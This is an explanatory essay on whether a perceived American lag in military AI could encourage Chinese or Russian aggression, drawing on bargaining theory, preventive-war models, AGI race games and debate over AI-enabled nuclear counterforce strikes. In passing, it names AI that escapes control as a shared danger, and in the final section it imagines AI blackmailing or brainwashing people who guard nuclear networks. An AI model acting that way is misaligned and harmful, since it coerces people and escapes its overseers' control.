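# Perceived US lag in military AI and the risk of Chinese or Russian aggression

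## The worry about falling behind in military AI

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence for intelligence work, targeting, planning, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and logistics. The United States, China and Russia all develop it. Since about 2021, some American officials and analysts have warned that the United States is losing its advantage over China in military AI, or soon could. Some also fear that a rival that sees the United States slipping will be more willing to use force, or to make harsher demands backed by the threat of force. A "perceived lag" is the belief, true or false, that one state's military AI is behind another's. False beliefs matter too, because a government decides whether to fight based on what it believes about the other side.

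Most versions of the argument have Taiwan in mind, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own and that Washington arms without a treaty promise to defend it. At its strongest the claim runs as follows. For decades American forces had better sensors, networks and precision weapons than any opponent, and a Chinese landing or blockade looked likely to fail against them. Suppose AI lets the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, find American ships sooner, steer swarms of drones and plan strikes faster than American commanders can respond. An operation that once looked hopeless then looks winnable, and Chinese leaders who want the island anyway have less reason to wait. For that to happen, four things must all be true:

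1. The United States lags in military AI, or seems to.
2. Beijing or Moscow notices, and believes what it sees.
3. Leaders there conclude that force or threats would now pay.
4. Nuclear weapons, American allies and the economic cost of a war do not stop them.

The claim also covers aggression short of invasion. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military described a campaign to "coerce" Taiwan into unification through military patrols, and a doubling of incursions into the island's air defence identification zone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Erickson (2026) points out in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon also found the PLA still moving toward the 2027 goal Xi Jinping set for it, despite purges among its leaders. Chinese pressure on Taiwan was therefore already growing for reasons that have little to do with AI, and anyone who blames a particular act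 on an American lag has to separate the lag's effect from those other causes.

### Who has made the claim

The fullest early statement of this worry came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. At a Pentagon press briefing on the commission's final report in April 2021, its vice chair, Robert Work, said that China was severely threatening American technological predominance for the first time since the Second World War. Seapower (2021) gave the commission's time limit as less than ten years. The report's chapter *AI and Warfare* predicted a "battlefield disadvantage" for American forces if they failed to adopt the right concepts for using AI. On aggression, the NSCAI summary said that AI was "further emboldening" adversaries to exploit the vulnerabilities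 of an open society, which fits hacking and disinformation better than a landing on Taiwan.

Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer (headlines wrongly called him the Pentagon's) over the slow pace of change, went further that October. He told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the race was "already over", according to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Within a day or so he softened this, and the Washington Times (2021) quoted him as saying that "we have not lost the war but we need to wake up". Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the forecast. In Government Executive's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021), he conceded that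 China had collected far more data on its own citizens but said this was not the same as an advantage in battle.

Later versions of this worry were more careful. *Eye to eye in AI* (Nurkin and Konaev, 2022) did not share Chaillan's "fatalist" view but agreed that time was short. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, argued that if the Pentagon did not adopt AI faster, the United States could lose the military superiority on which its allies' security depends. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), listed five ways in which military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict between the two countries. The first was a set of separate improvements that add up to a Chinese military edge.

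By 2025 and 2026 the warning had become routine. *Deterrence Amid Rising Tensions* (2025), testimony to a House committee from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, opened by saying that America's ability to defeat a coercive attack on Taiwan "continues to shrink", though the witness meant the whole military balance and not AI alone. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and two other former security officials wrote in *AI isn’t the future of our national security. It’s the present* that the era of America's unquestioned military edge "is over" (Dunford, Townsend and Morell). In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told an audience in Washington that failing to lead in AI would endanger American military and economic superiority. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks in *Китай может обойти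 США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), under a headline saying that China could overtake the United States in AI. American warnings of a lag therefore reach the people whose conclusions the warners fear, though it is unclear whether anyone in the Kremlin believes them.

The most alarming version of this worry is that a lost lead would be permanent. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril. Brose argued that a country behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI helps to build still better AI.

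Most of these people argue at length that the United States is slipping but say much less about why Beijing would then choose war. Several also sell the remedy they propose or advise companies that do. Brose runs a company that makes autonomous weapons, and Flournoy's essay discloses advisory work for two AI defence firms. These ties do not make them wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence on the steps from a US lag to war, which they mostly take for granted.

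People have doubted the claim for as long as it has been made. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* likened the commission's report to the weapons "gaps" of the Cold War. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who fear China will win the race if America slows down misjudge what Beijing can do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the commission's lasting influence on policy and on the officials who carried it out.

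The most careful objection is to the phrase "arms race". Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, used a standard definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which two rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 percent a year rather than the usual 4 or 5. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argued that American military AI came nowhere near meeting this definition, citing a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of the defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon that can be counted, such as a missile. Scharre preferred to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and worried that talk of a race would push armed forces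 to field untested systems. As a precedent, he cited the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft, whose developers were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later brought down an aircraft with 19 service members aboard.

The spending figure is now old, but the point about definitions still holds. It doesn't refute the claim about aggression, however, because a state can fall behind without being in an arms race. Scharre himself now thinks the American advantage is disappearing, and in a June 2026 essay he called the position between the United States and China "essentially technological parity" (Scharre, 2026).

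### What deters an attack on Taiwan

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making the expected result look bad to it. The defender can threaten to make the attack fail, or to punish the attacker afterwards. A simple inequality shows where AI comes in. Let p be the chance of success that Beijing gives an attack, B what it would gain by winning, C what the war would cost it either way (ships, soldiers, trade, the risk of nuclear escalation), and S the value it puts on leaving Taiwan alone for now. Force looks worthwhile when

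p × B − C > S.

A perceived American lag increases the risk of aggression mainly by raising p, Beijing's estimate of its chance of success. With invented numbers, say B = 100, C = 60 and S = 0, attacking would seem worthwhile to Beijing only if p were above 0.6. News that raised p from 0.55 to 0.65 would cross that threshold, while a larger rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would not. The same AI gap could therefore be harmless in one year and dangerous in another, depending on how close Chinese leaders already were to the threshold.

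Technology can also lower p. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, argued at a defence forum in December 2025 that cheap drones mostly favour the defender. If both sides have them, he said in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), an assault may need something more like twenty or a hundred attackers for each defender, rather than the traditional three. If so, Taiwan might hold even against a PLA with somewhat better AI, provided it and its friends had many drones. Paparo still wanted AI to help deter adversaries by making sure they know the cost of aggression "far outweighs any benefit".

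A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply, usually because they are hidden on submarines. As long as the United States has one, no lead in targeting software would let China attack American cities safely. It protects Taiwan less well, since Beijing may doubt that an American president would risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Taipei. Deterring an attack on Taiwan therefore depends heavily on conventional forces, which are the forces military AI would change soonest.

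None of this works unless the rival knows what it faces, so states use signalling, which means acts that show their strength or intentions. Because any state can make false claims, rivals give more weight to a costly signal, an act that a state without the claimed strength or intention would be unable or unwilling to copy. Paparo used similar reasoning when he told senators in April 2026 that victory in the war with Iran would help deter a Chinese assault on Taiwan, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. But the rival also has to read the signal correctly. Patrick Cronin, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, imagines Chinese planners who trust an AI model's forecast of American behaviour so much that they dismiss real warnings as bluff. In that case, Beijing's faith in its own AI would cause the war, whatever the state of American AI.

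Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or escalating. Two rivals can deter each other for years and still lack it. Paparo spoke of using AI to "dazzle, deceive, destroy" an enemy's ability to see. Such a tool is most useful in the first hours, before the enemy has fired, so if both fleets near Taiwan had one, each commander would have a reason to strike first. Scharre adds in a 2021 essay that once machines fight faster than people can decide, leaders may find a clash hard to stop. Stock exchanges face a similar problem with automated trading and halt it when prices move too fast, but there is no equivalent authority to halt a naval battle.

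### Two dangers that point opposite ways

Everything so far concerns opportunistic aggression, which is force or coercion by a state that thinks it is ahead and can win more now. An older and opposite danger is preventive attack, which is force used now by a state that expects to be weaker later. In the inequality above, that expectation lowers S, the value of leaving things alone. Suppose Chinese leaders expect American AI to make Taiwan unreachable within ten years. If that lowers S to −20, the chance of success they need drops from 0.6 to 0.4, though their forces are no better than before.

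The first danger, opportunism, comes from an American lag, and the second, preventive attack, comes from an American lead, so their remedies conflict. Someone who fears opportunism wants the Pentagon to move faster and advanced chips kept out of China. To a government that fears permanent inferiority, those measures look like a sign that its chance to act is disappearing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "cornered China" that responds to American technology controls by seeking leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony in favour of tighter controls, interprets Xi's drive for home-made chips as a sign of frustration, "even desperation", and recommends keeping China in second place. The witness treated the desperation as good news, though it is a warning sign under the logic of preventive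 attack.

Brose's argument about unrecoverable leads has the same difficulty. If a country that falls behind can never catch up, that applies to Beijing as much as to Washington, and the side that believes it is losing has the strongest reason to act before the gap becomes permanent. Sam Bresnick, who studies the PLA at Georgetown University, told Lawfare that Americans fear China is catching up, while Chinese experts fear that China is still behind and that the gap may be widening. If both fears are sincere, either country could have a motive for preventive action. The two dangers can also combine. If China felt strong around Taiwan now but expected American AI to undo that strength, it would see both an opportunity to attack and a reason not to wait.

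The case for opportunistic aggression is weaker for Russia. Nurkin and Konaev judged its technology far less developed than China's, and no one in this debate seriously argues that Russia leads in AI. It does have large numbers of drones and years of experience using them in Ukraine. The claim therefore applies to Russia only if Moscow believes that war experience and numbers outweigh better software, or that Washington is too stretched to respond.

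### Having models and using them

Much of the argument about who is ahead conflates the quality of the AI models that a country's companies build with how widely its armed forces use AI. At the same forum in December 2025, Emil Michael said that the United States was ahead in AI, with the most innovative companies and the best chips, but that his own department of three million people was "vastly under utilizing" it. Flournoy had made the same complaint two years earlier, blaming too few technical staff, unfinished data systems, budgets that Congress fixes in advance, and purchasing officers whose training is in ships and jets.

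A country can have advanced technology without its military making much use of it. Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its military is only beginning to adopt AI, according to *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026).

History gives some support to the view that how a military uses technology matters more than how advanced it is. Scharre notes that Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier and had some of the best aircraft technology, but gave naval aviation to the air force instead of the navy and fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War. He also cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Most of these wars, then, were fought with roughly equal equipment, and something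 else decided them. Scharre puts Chinese models a few months behind American ones, and armed forces take far longer than that to absorb a new tool. The title of a Cipher Brief article, *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, states the same conclusion.

One reservation is that using AI across a whole military takes enormous computing power, so a country short of chips may be unable to widely deploy a model it has copied. Another is that the lesson of the carriers assumes technology improves at a pace organisations can follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, might break that assumption. Mark Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* treats the pursuit of AGI as a separate race from the familiar one with China.

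The distinction complicates the claim about aggression. Anyone can look up how American and Chinese models score on public tests, but how well an armed force uses AI is mostly secret, and its own commanders may not know until they fight. The lag that would matter most over Taiwan is therefore the one Chinese leaders can see least clearly, and they might misjudge it in either direction.

No state has yet gone to war over an AI gap, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal theory can show when a shift in power makes fighting rational, but only for leaders who reason as the model assumes. During the Cold War, real governments feared or faked technological gaps, but those gaps were in bombers and missiles, which spies could eventually count. Statistical studies cover many wars and crises, but their data include almost nothing about software. Wargames can let players use AI, but the players know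 that nobody will die. The record of 2025 and 2026 is the only evidence about these governments and this technology, and it consists largely of speeches, budgets and leaks from people with reasons to exaggerate. Because these kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, agreement among them would be stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

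## Bargaining theory: when a technological gap leads to war

Beijing would rather attack than leave Taiwan alone when p × B − C > S. Even then, war may not happen, because Washington can offer Beijing something to avoid it. War destroys ships, soldiers and trade that both sides value, so some settlement ought to leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated this as the central puzzle about war and asked what could stop rational governments from finding that settlement.

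Fearon's illustration uses money. Two players have $100 to divide. If they cannot agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player (half of 100, less 20), so any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31 leaves both better off than a fight. More generally, let p be the chance that state A beats state B, and let cA and cB be what war would cost each of them, as fractions of the prize. If neither likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

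p − cA < x < p + cB.

This range is cA + cB wide, so it always exists if war has any cost. A change in p moves the range up or down but does not close it. This is a problem for the claim that an American lag leads to war, because a lag mainly changes p.

Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational states fight. One is that states have private information about their own strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit greater strength later.

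### A lag that only one side sees

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's true chance of winning a war over Taiwan is 0.4 and that war would cost each side 0.1, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute. Any arrangement that gives China a share between 0.3 and 0.5 is better for both sides than war. Now suppose Chinese leaders become convinced that AI has raised their chance to 0.7, while Washington still thinks it is 0.4. China wants at least 0.6 and Washington will concede at most 0.5, so no deal is acceptable to both.

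| China's chance of winning, as each side sees it | Least China accepts | Most Washington concedes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A deal exists |
| China thinks 0.7, Washington 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No deal exists |
| Both think 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | A deal exists, on worse terms for Washington |
| China thinks 0.4, Washington 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | A deal exists, and Washington may concede far too much |

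No deal is possible when China's estimate exceeds Washington's by more than the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2. A lag therefore risks war if the two governments disagree about it, but shifts the terms of the deal if both see it. If China holds 0.35 today and both governments' estimates rise to 0.7, Beijing will demand much more and Washington, on this logic, will give way. That would be a serious loss for the United States and probably a disaster for Taiwan, but it would result from coercion rather than invasion.

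If only Washington believes the US lags in military AI, war becomes less likely, but Washington makes needless concessions. American alarm becomes dangerous if officials exaggerate the lag in public to win budgets and Beijing believes them, but American war planners privately do not. The second row of the table describes this case, and also the case where the lag is real and Washington fails to notice it.

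Russia made this kind of mistake in 1904, which is Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how far a decade of reform had improved their own largely untested army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government refused, sure that Japan would not dare to attack.

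Japan could not simply correct the error. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan. Fearon proved a version of the first point. When governments lose nothing by making a statement, they will all say whatever gets them the best terms, so a rival learns nothing useful and makes the same demand as before. A government can reveal more through actions that a bluffer would be reluctant to take, but many of these, such as mobilising troops, work because they create a real risk of war.

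AI probably makes the problem worse. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to advanced systems and notes that analysts can use satellites to help estimate a rival's data-centre capacity, but not to learn what algorithms run inside. Spies in the leading project could supply some of that information. Delaney thinks more openness would probably reduce the chance of war, but admits that a country might also be more frightened by what it learned.

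Fearon gave a reason to doubt that secrets about strength often cause wars. If they did, he argued, diplomatic records should show leaders who saw a rival stand firm and concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He suspected that many disagreements about strength arise because the question is hard, so analysts with the same facts reach different answers. That seems very likely with AI, since no two great powers have used it in a war against each other. If so, Beijing and Washington might still disagree widely about their relative strength even after a full exchange of secrets.

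Agreement about strength doesn't guarantee peace either. Suppose both sides put China's chance of winning at 0.4, but Beijing thinks Washington's losses from war are equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. Washington would accept a demand for 0.5 in either case. It would accept a demand for 0.8 only if its losses would be 0.4. Otherwise the demand would lead to a war worth 0.3 to China, so demanding 0.8 gives China an average of 0.55. Beijing therefore does better by demanding 0.8, despite the even chance of war. A lag that both sides see can still lead to war if Beijing is unsure how much Americans care about Taiwan.

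A state may also fight to correct a false impression of its strength. Fearon suggests that a rising state might seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a state in apparent decline might do so to show that it is not as weak as they think. A perceived American lag could therefore make Washington more willing to use force somewhere, if only to show what its military can do.

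### Fear of a weaker future

Private information cannot explain every war. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in the usual models of private information, better information brings peace. But Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give it to him. Powell therefore looked for reasons to fight that would remain even if each government knew everything about the other.

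His main answer is a large, rapid shift in power, and a simplified version needs only two periods. A prize of 1 is at stake in each period, and a war in the first settles both. The declining state would win that war with chance q1. By the second period its chance has fallen to q2, and bargaining then gives it a share of q2. If it fights at once it expects 2q1 − c, where c is its cost of war. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get is 1 + q2, and only if its rival hands over the entire first-period prize to avoid an attack. So it fights if

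2q1 − c > 1 + q2.

Suppose q1 is 0.8 and q2 is 0.4. If the cost of war is 0.1, war is worth 1.5 and peace at most 1.4, so the state attacks. If the cost is 0.3, war is worth only 1.3, so the state keeps the peace. If the decline is mild, with q2 at 0.7, peace can be worth up to 1.7, and the state does not attack even when the cost is 0.1.

The rising state would promise the declining state a larger share later to avoid an attack while it is still weak. But both governments know that once it is strong, it will have a strong incentive to break that promise. Fearon points out that the declining state may therefore attack even if it never expects its rival to invade, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and no Russian promise to hold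 back would have been enforceable. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

In the case of Taiwan, China is the declining state if its leaders expect American AI to undo their present strength around the island. Rearranged, the inequality means that a state fights when its expected fall, q1 − q2, exceeds (1 − q1) + c. A state whose present chance is 0.5 or less would therefore never attack for this reason, however far it expected to fall. That would rule out an attack by China in the earlier example, where its chance is 0.4. But this result depends on the model having only two periods, and the incentive to attack before the decline grows with the number of periods that follow it. Over five periods, with a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 after the first, an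 immediate war is worth 2 − c to China and peace at most 1.4, so China would fight at any cost below 0.6.

Powell's own model continues indefinitely. If governments are very patient and war permanently destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the declining state is sure to fight when its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the stakes and about 0.43 if it destroys three tenths. If war would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, because a chance of winning can't increase by more than 1. Nuclear weapons matter because they can make d very large.

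Delaney imagines an extreme shift in power, in which the first country to build artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. No outside power could then punish it for breaking a promise. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10 percent, because even a superintelligence would struggle to eliminate a rival's second-strike force. The model cannot be used to settle this disagreement, but the answer matters because a decisive strategic advantage would exceed Powell's threshold, while a gradual improvement in targeting software would not.

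The same logic applies in a crisis. If striking first would help, a government that waits gives its rival the chance to do it instead. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that Powell treats this as equivalent to a large, rapid loss of power. Suppose an AI tool for blinding the enemy's sensors gives China a 0.55 chance of winning if it strikes first and 0.3 if the Americans do. If war costs each side 0.1, China will hold back only if a deal gives it at least 0.45 of what is in dispute, and Washington will hold back only if China gets no more than 0.4. Both would prefer a deal that gave China, for example, 0.42 to the war that follows, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon thought this pure case was rare, since even in July 1914, when leaders had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason this way. He argued that such an advantage more often narrows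 the range of possible deals, which makes every other cause of war more dangerous.

A concession can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Taiwan raises the same problem today, because a bargain over the island and its chip factories might also be a bargain over who can run AI on a large scale. Powell, building on later work by Fearon, shows that concessions of this kind don't cause war if each one changes the military balance only slightly, but a single concession that changes it a lot can. Control of the chip plants would be a large concession in this sense, unlike fishing rights.

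Powell also describes a motive for war that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but decide that the expense of doing so is worse than a war. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless effort to stay ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. An AI competition that consumed a growing share of both countries' economies could create the same motive, though neither country's military spending on AI is anywhere near that point.

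### Programmes that a rival cannot see

In Powell's preventive-war model, the shift in power happens without a government choosing it, as it might through faster economic growth. A military AI programme, however, is a deliberate investment. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts result from such investments, and that this changes the model's result. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the investment and peace holds. If the rival might miss it, a government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the programme after the balance of power has shifted. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme.

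The two-period example roughly illustrates the effect. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop from 0.8 to 0.4 if its rival has a secret programme and otherwise stay at 0.8. With a war cost of 0.1, the state attacks once it thinks the programme is more than 75 percent likely to exist. If it puts the likelihood at 80 percent, it attacks knowing there is a one in five chance that no programme exists.

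Debs and Monteiro had Iraq in 2003 in mind. The political scientist David Lake praised their model in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva but doubted that it fitted the case. He argued that the Bush administration was not uncertain, because it had convinced itself that Iraq was building weapons of mass destruction. He also argued that Saddam Hussein kept his intentions obscure partly to deter Iran and his own potentially rebellious population, which a two-player model leaves out, and that Washington gave no realistic thought to the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. This record gives reason to doubt that leaders in Beijing or Washington would weigh an AI gap coolly.

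Military AI looks like the dangerous kind of investment, because its most important parts are software and training that outsiders can't count. Yet both countries also spend on it openly, and neither has attacked the other to stop it. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, either the visible part of the effort does not promise a large enough shift in power, or the losses from a war would be too great. If the expected losses explain the restraint, they should also discourage an attack on a programme that one side only suspects.

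### The AGI race as a game

Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, model the race to AGI as a formal game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each country and mutual sabotage is worth 1, while a country that sabotages a cooperating rival gets 4 and the rival gets 0. Each country gets more from sabotage whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both choose it and get 1.

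Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play helps players cooperate in many prisoner's dilemmas, but Fearon had argued that it might not when a player could lose everything in one round, because that player would have no later round in which to punish the betrayal. Of Root's additions, only dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of the technology.

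In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give each country a milder choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both tend to speed up. If the perceived risks outweigh the advantage, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic game assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and that both have the same information. The first assumption is hard to accept when Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and the second leaves out disagreement about who is ahead.

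Both results depend heavily on which moves the games allow. A basic prisoner's dilemma doesn't let players make offers, so it assumes the failure to reach a deal that Fearon set out to explain. Sabotage also differs from war, and we can learn little about an invasion of Taiwan from a game in which countries damage each other's data centres unless someone explains how the sabotage would lead to the invasion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, by Mazarr, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Root's framework allows this only if the two governments come to see the shared dangers as large enough.

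### How well the assumptions fit Taiwan

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor, though he acknowledged that domestic politics matters too. Powell shows that if the faction in power is more likely to keep power after a victorious war than after a settlement, it may choose war even though the country as a whole would do better to settle, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total. This incentive grows as victory looks more likely, so a perceived American lag could make war attractive to an insecure Chinese leadership even when China as a whole would still do better to settle. Taiwan is a further complication, because any bargain between Beijing and Washington would be about a third party with its own army and voters.

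Sovereignty over Taiwan may also seem impossible to divide. Fearon was sceptical of such claims because governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal, though he accepted that nationalism has made territory much harder to trade than it was for eighteenth-century princes. Powell argues that a deal is possible in principle even if the prize can't be divided. If China had a 40% chance of winning a war, the two sides could draw lots for the island at those odds and avoid the losses from fighting. Nobody will do this, and Powell's explanation is that the loser would refuse to accept the draw, which is again a commitment problem. In practice, the present arrangement already divides the prize in a sense, since the island governs itself while Beijing claims it. If leaders in Beijing decided to accept nothing short of unification, the practical range of deals could vanish without any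 change in AI.

The calculations also need an agreed measure of strength, or at least estimates that two governments could compare. There is no common unit for how well a headquarters uses software, so their estimates could differ widely. But *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a particular war starts is partly a matter of chance. Two crises with the same AI gap and the same beliefs about it could therefore end differently, which is one reason to look at statistical tests across many cases.

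Finally, the two-period example assumes that a war in the first period settles the second. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that theories of this type do not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem, unless it destroys one of the states. The assumption is partly plausible for Taiwan. A Chinese victory might well decide who holds the island for decades, but it would not stop American companies from training better models, though it could cut off their supply of chips. A Chinese leader who feared losing Taiwan would therefore have a clearer reason to attack than one who feared American AI in general.

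## Analyses of advanced AI, preventive attack and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons could make a war between the United States and China so destructive that, in Powell's model, no shift in power would justify starting it. An AI lead would therefore justify a war only if its holder could escape nuclear retaliation. Analysts disagree about whether that could happen, and their views on preventive attack largely depend on their answer.

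Nuclear weapons weaken the usual link between strength and bargaining power. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

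On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways to take away a rival's second-strike force. A state could destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to remove the threat of retaliation.

### The case for a disarming strike

A research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead could do all this by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to meet six requirements at once:

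1. Prevent "launch on warning", in which the defender fires back as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles.
2. Find and destroy the defender's submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile missile launchers.
4. Destroy its missile silos.
5. Intercept whatever survives.
6. Overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept these out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, every dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten on defence. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

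The tenfold saving is a weak step in this argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 or 22 percent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 percent. Even if AI made everything except production free, a tenfold saving would still require cutting between two-thirds and four-fifths of the production cost, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale answers that many components are expensive mainly because companies test them heavily and make few of them. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost a few thousand. That makes large savings plausible for satellites, but it does not establish a tenfold saving across a whole arsenal.

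In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to carry out such a strike. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, so China would have equally good models long before the United States finished building the weapons. His scenario requires the lead to grow several times larger, which he thinks could happen if better AI speeds up AI research and laboratories stop leaking ideas to one another.

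The AI may arrive sooner than Pimpale expects. He forecasts systems that can complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, and leading models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But he considers mass production of the sensors a bigger uncertainty than the science, because much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten and hard for AI to learn.

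### Fearon's and Geist's objections

Fearon complains that people who argue about superintelligence can answer every defence by imagining a new AI capability. If AI could break into a country's nuclear command network, the country could disconnect it from all other networks (an "air gap"). If AI could then brainwash or blackmail the people with access to the isolated network, Fearon admits he has no reply, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence could not do.

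An advanced AI could not predict everything. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI can know the result before the order goes out, because it lacks the information. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route the same way.

Nobody can practise destroying every Chinese or Russian nuclear weapon at the same moment, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it every day. If such a strike had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each was 99.9 percent reliable, it would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Backup systems would improve those odds, but planners would still have to estimate the reliability of every part, including the backups, without a real test. They could run simulations, which AI might improve, but Fearon argues that it would be very hard to tell better forecasts from misleading ones. Lalwani made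 the same point by asking whether a president would simply trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

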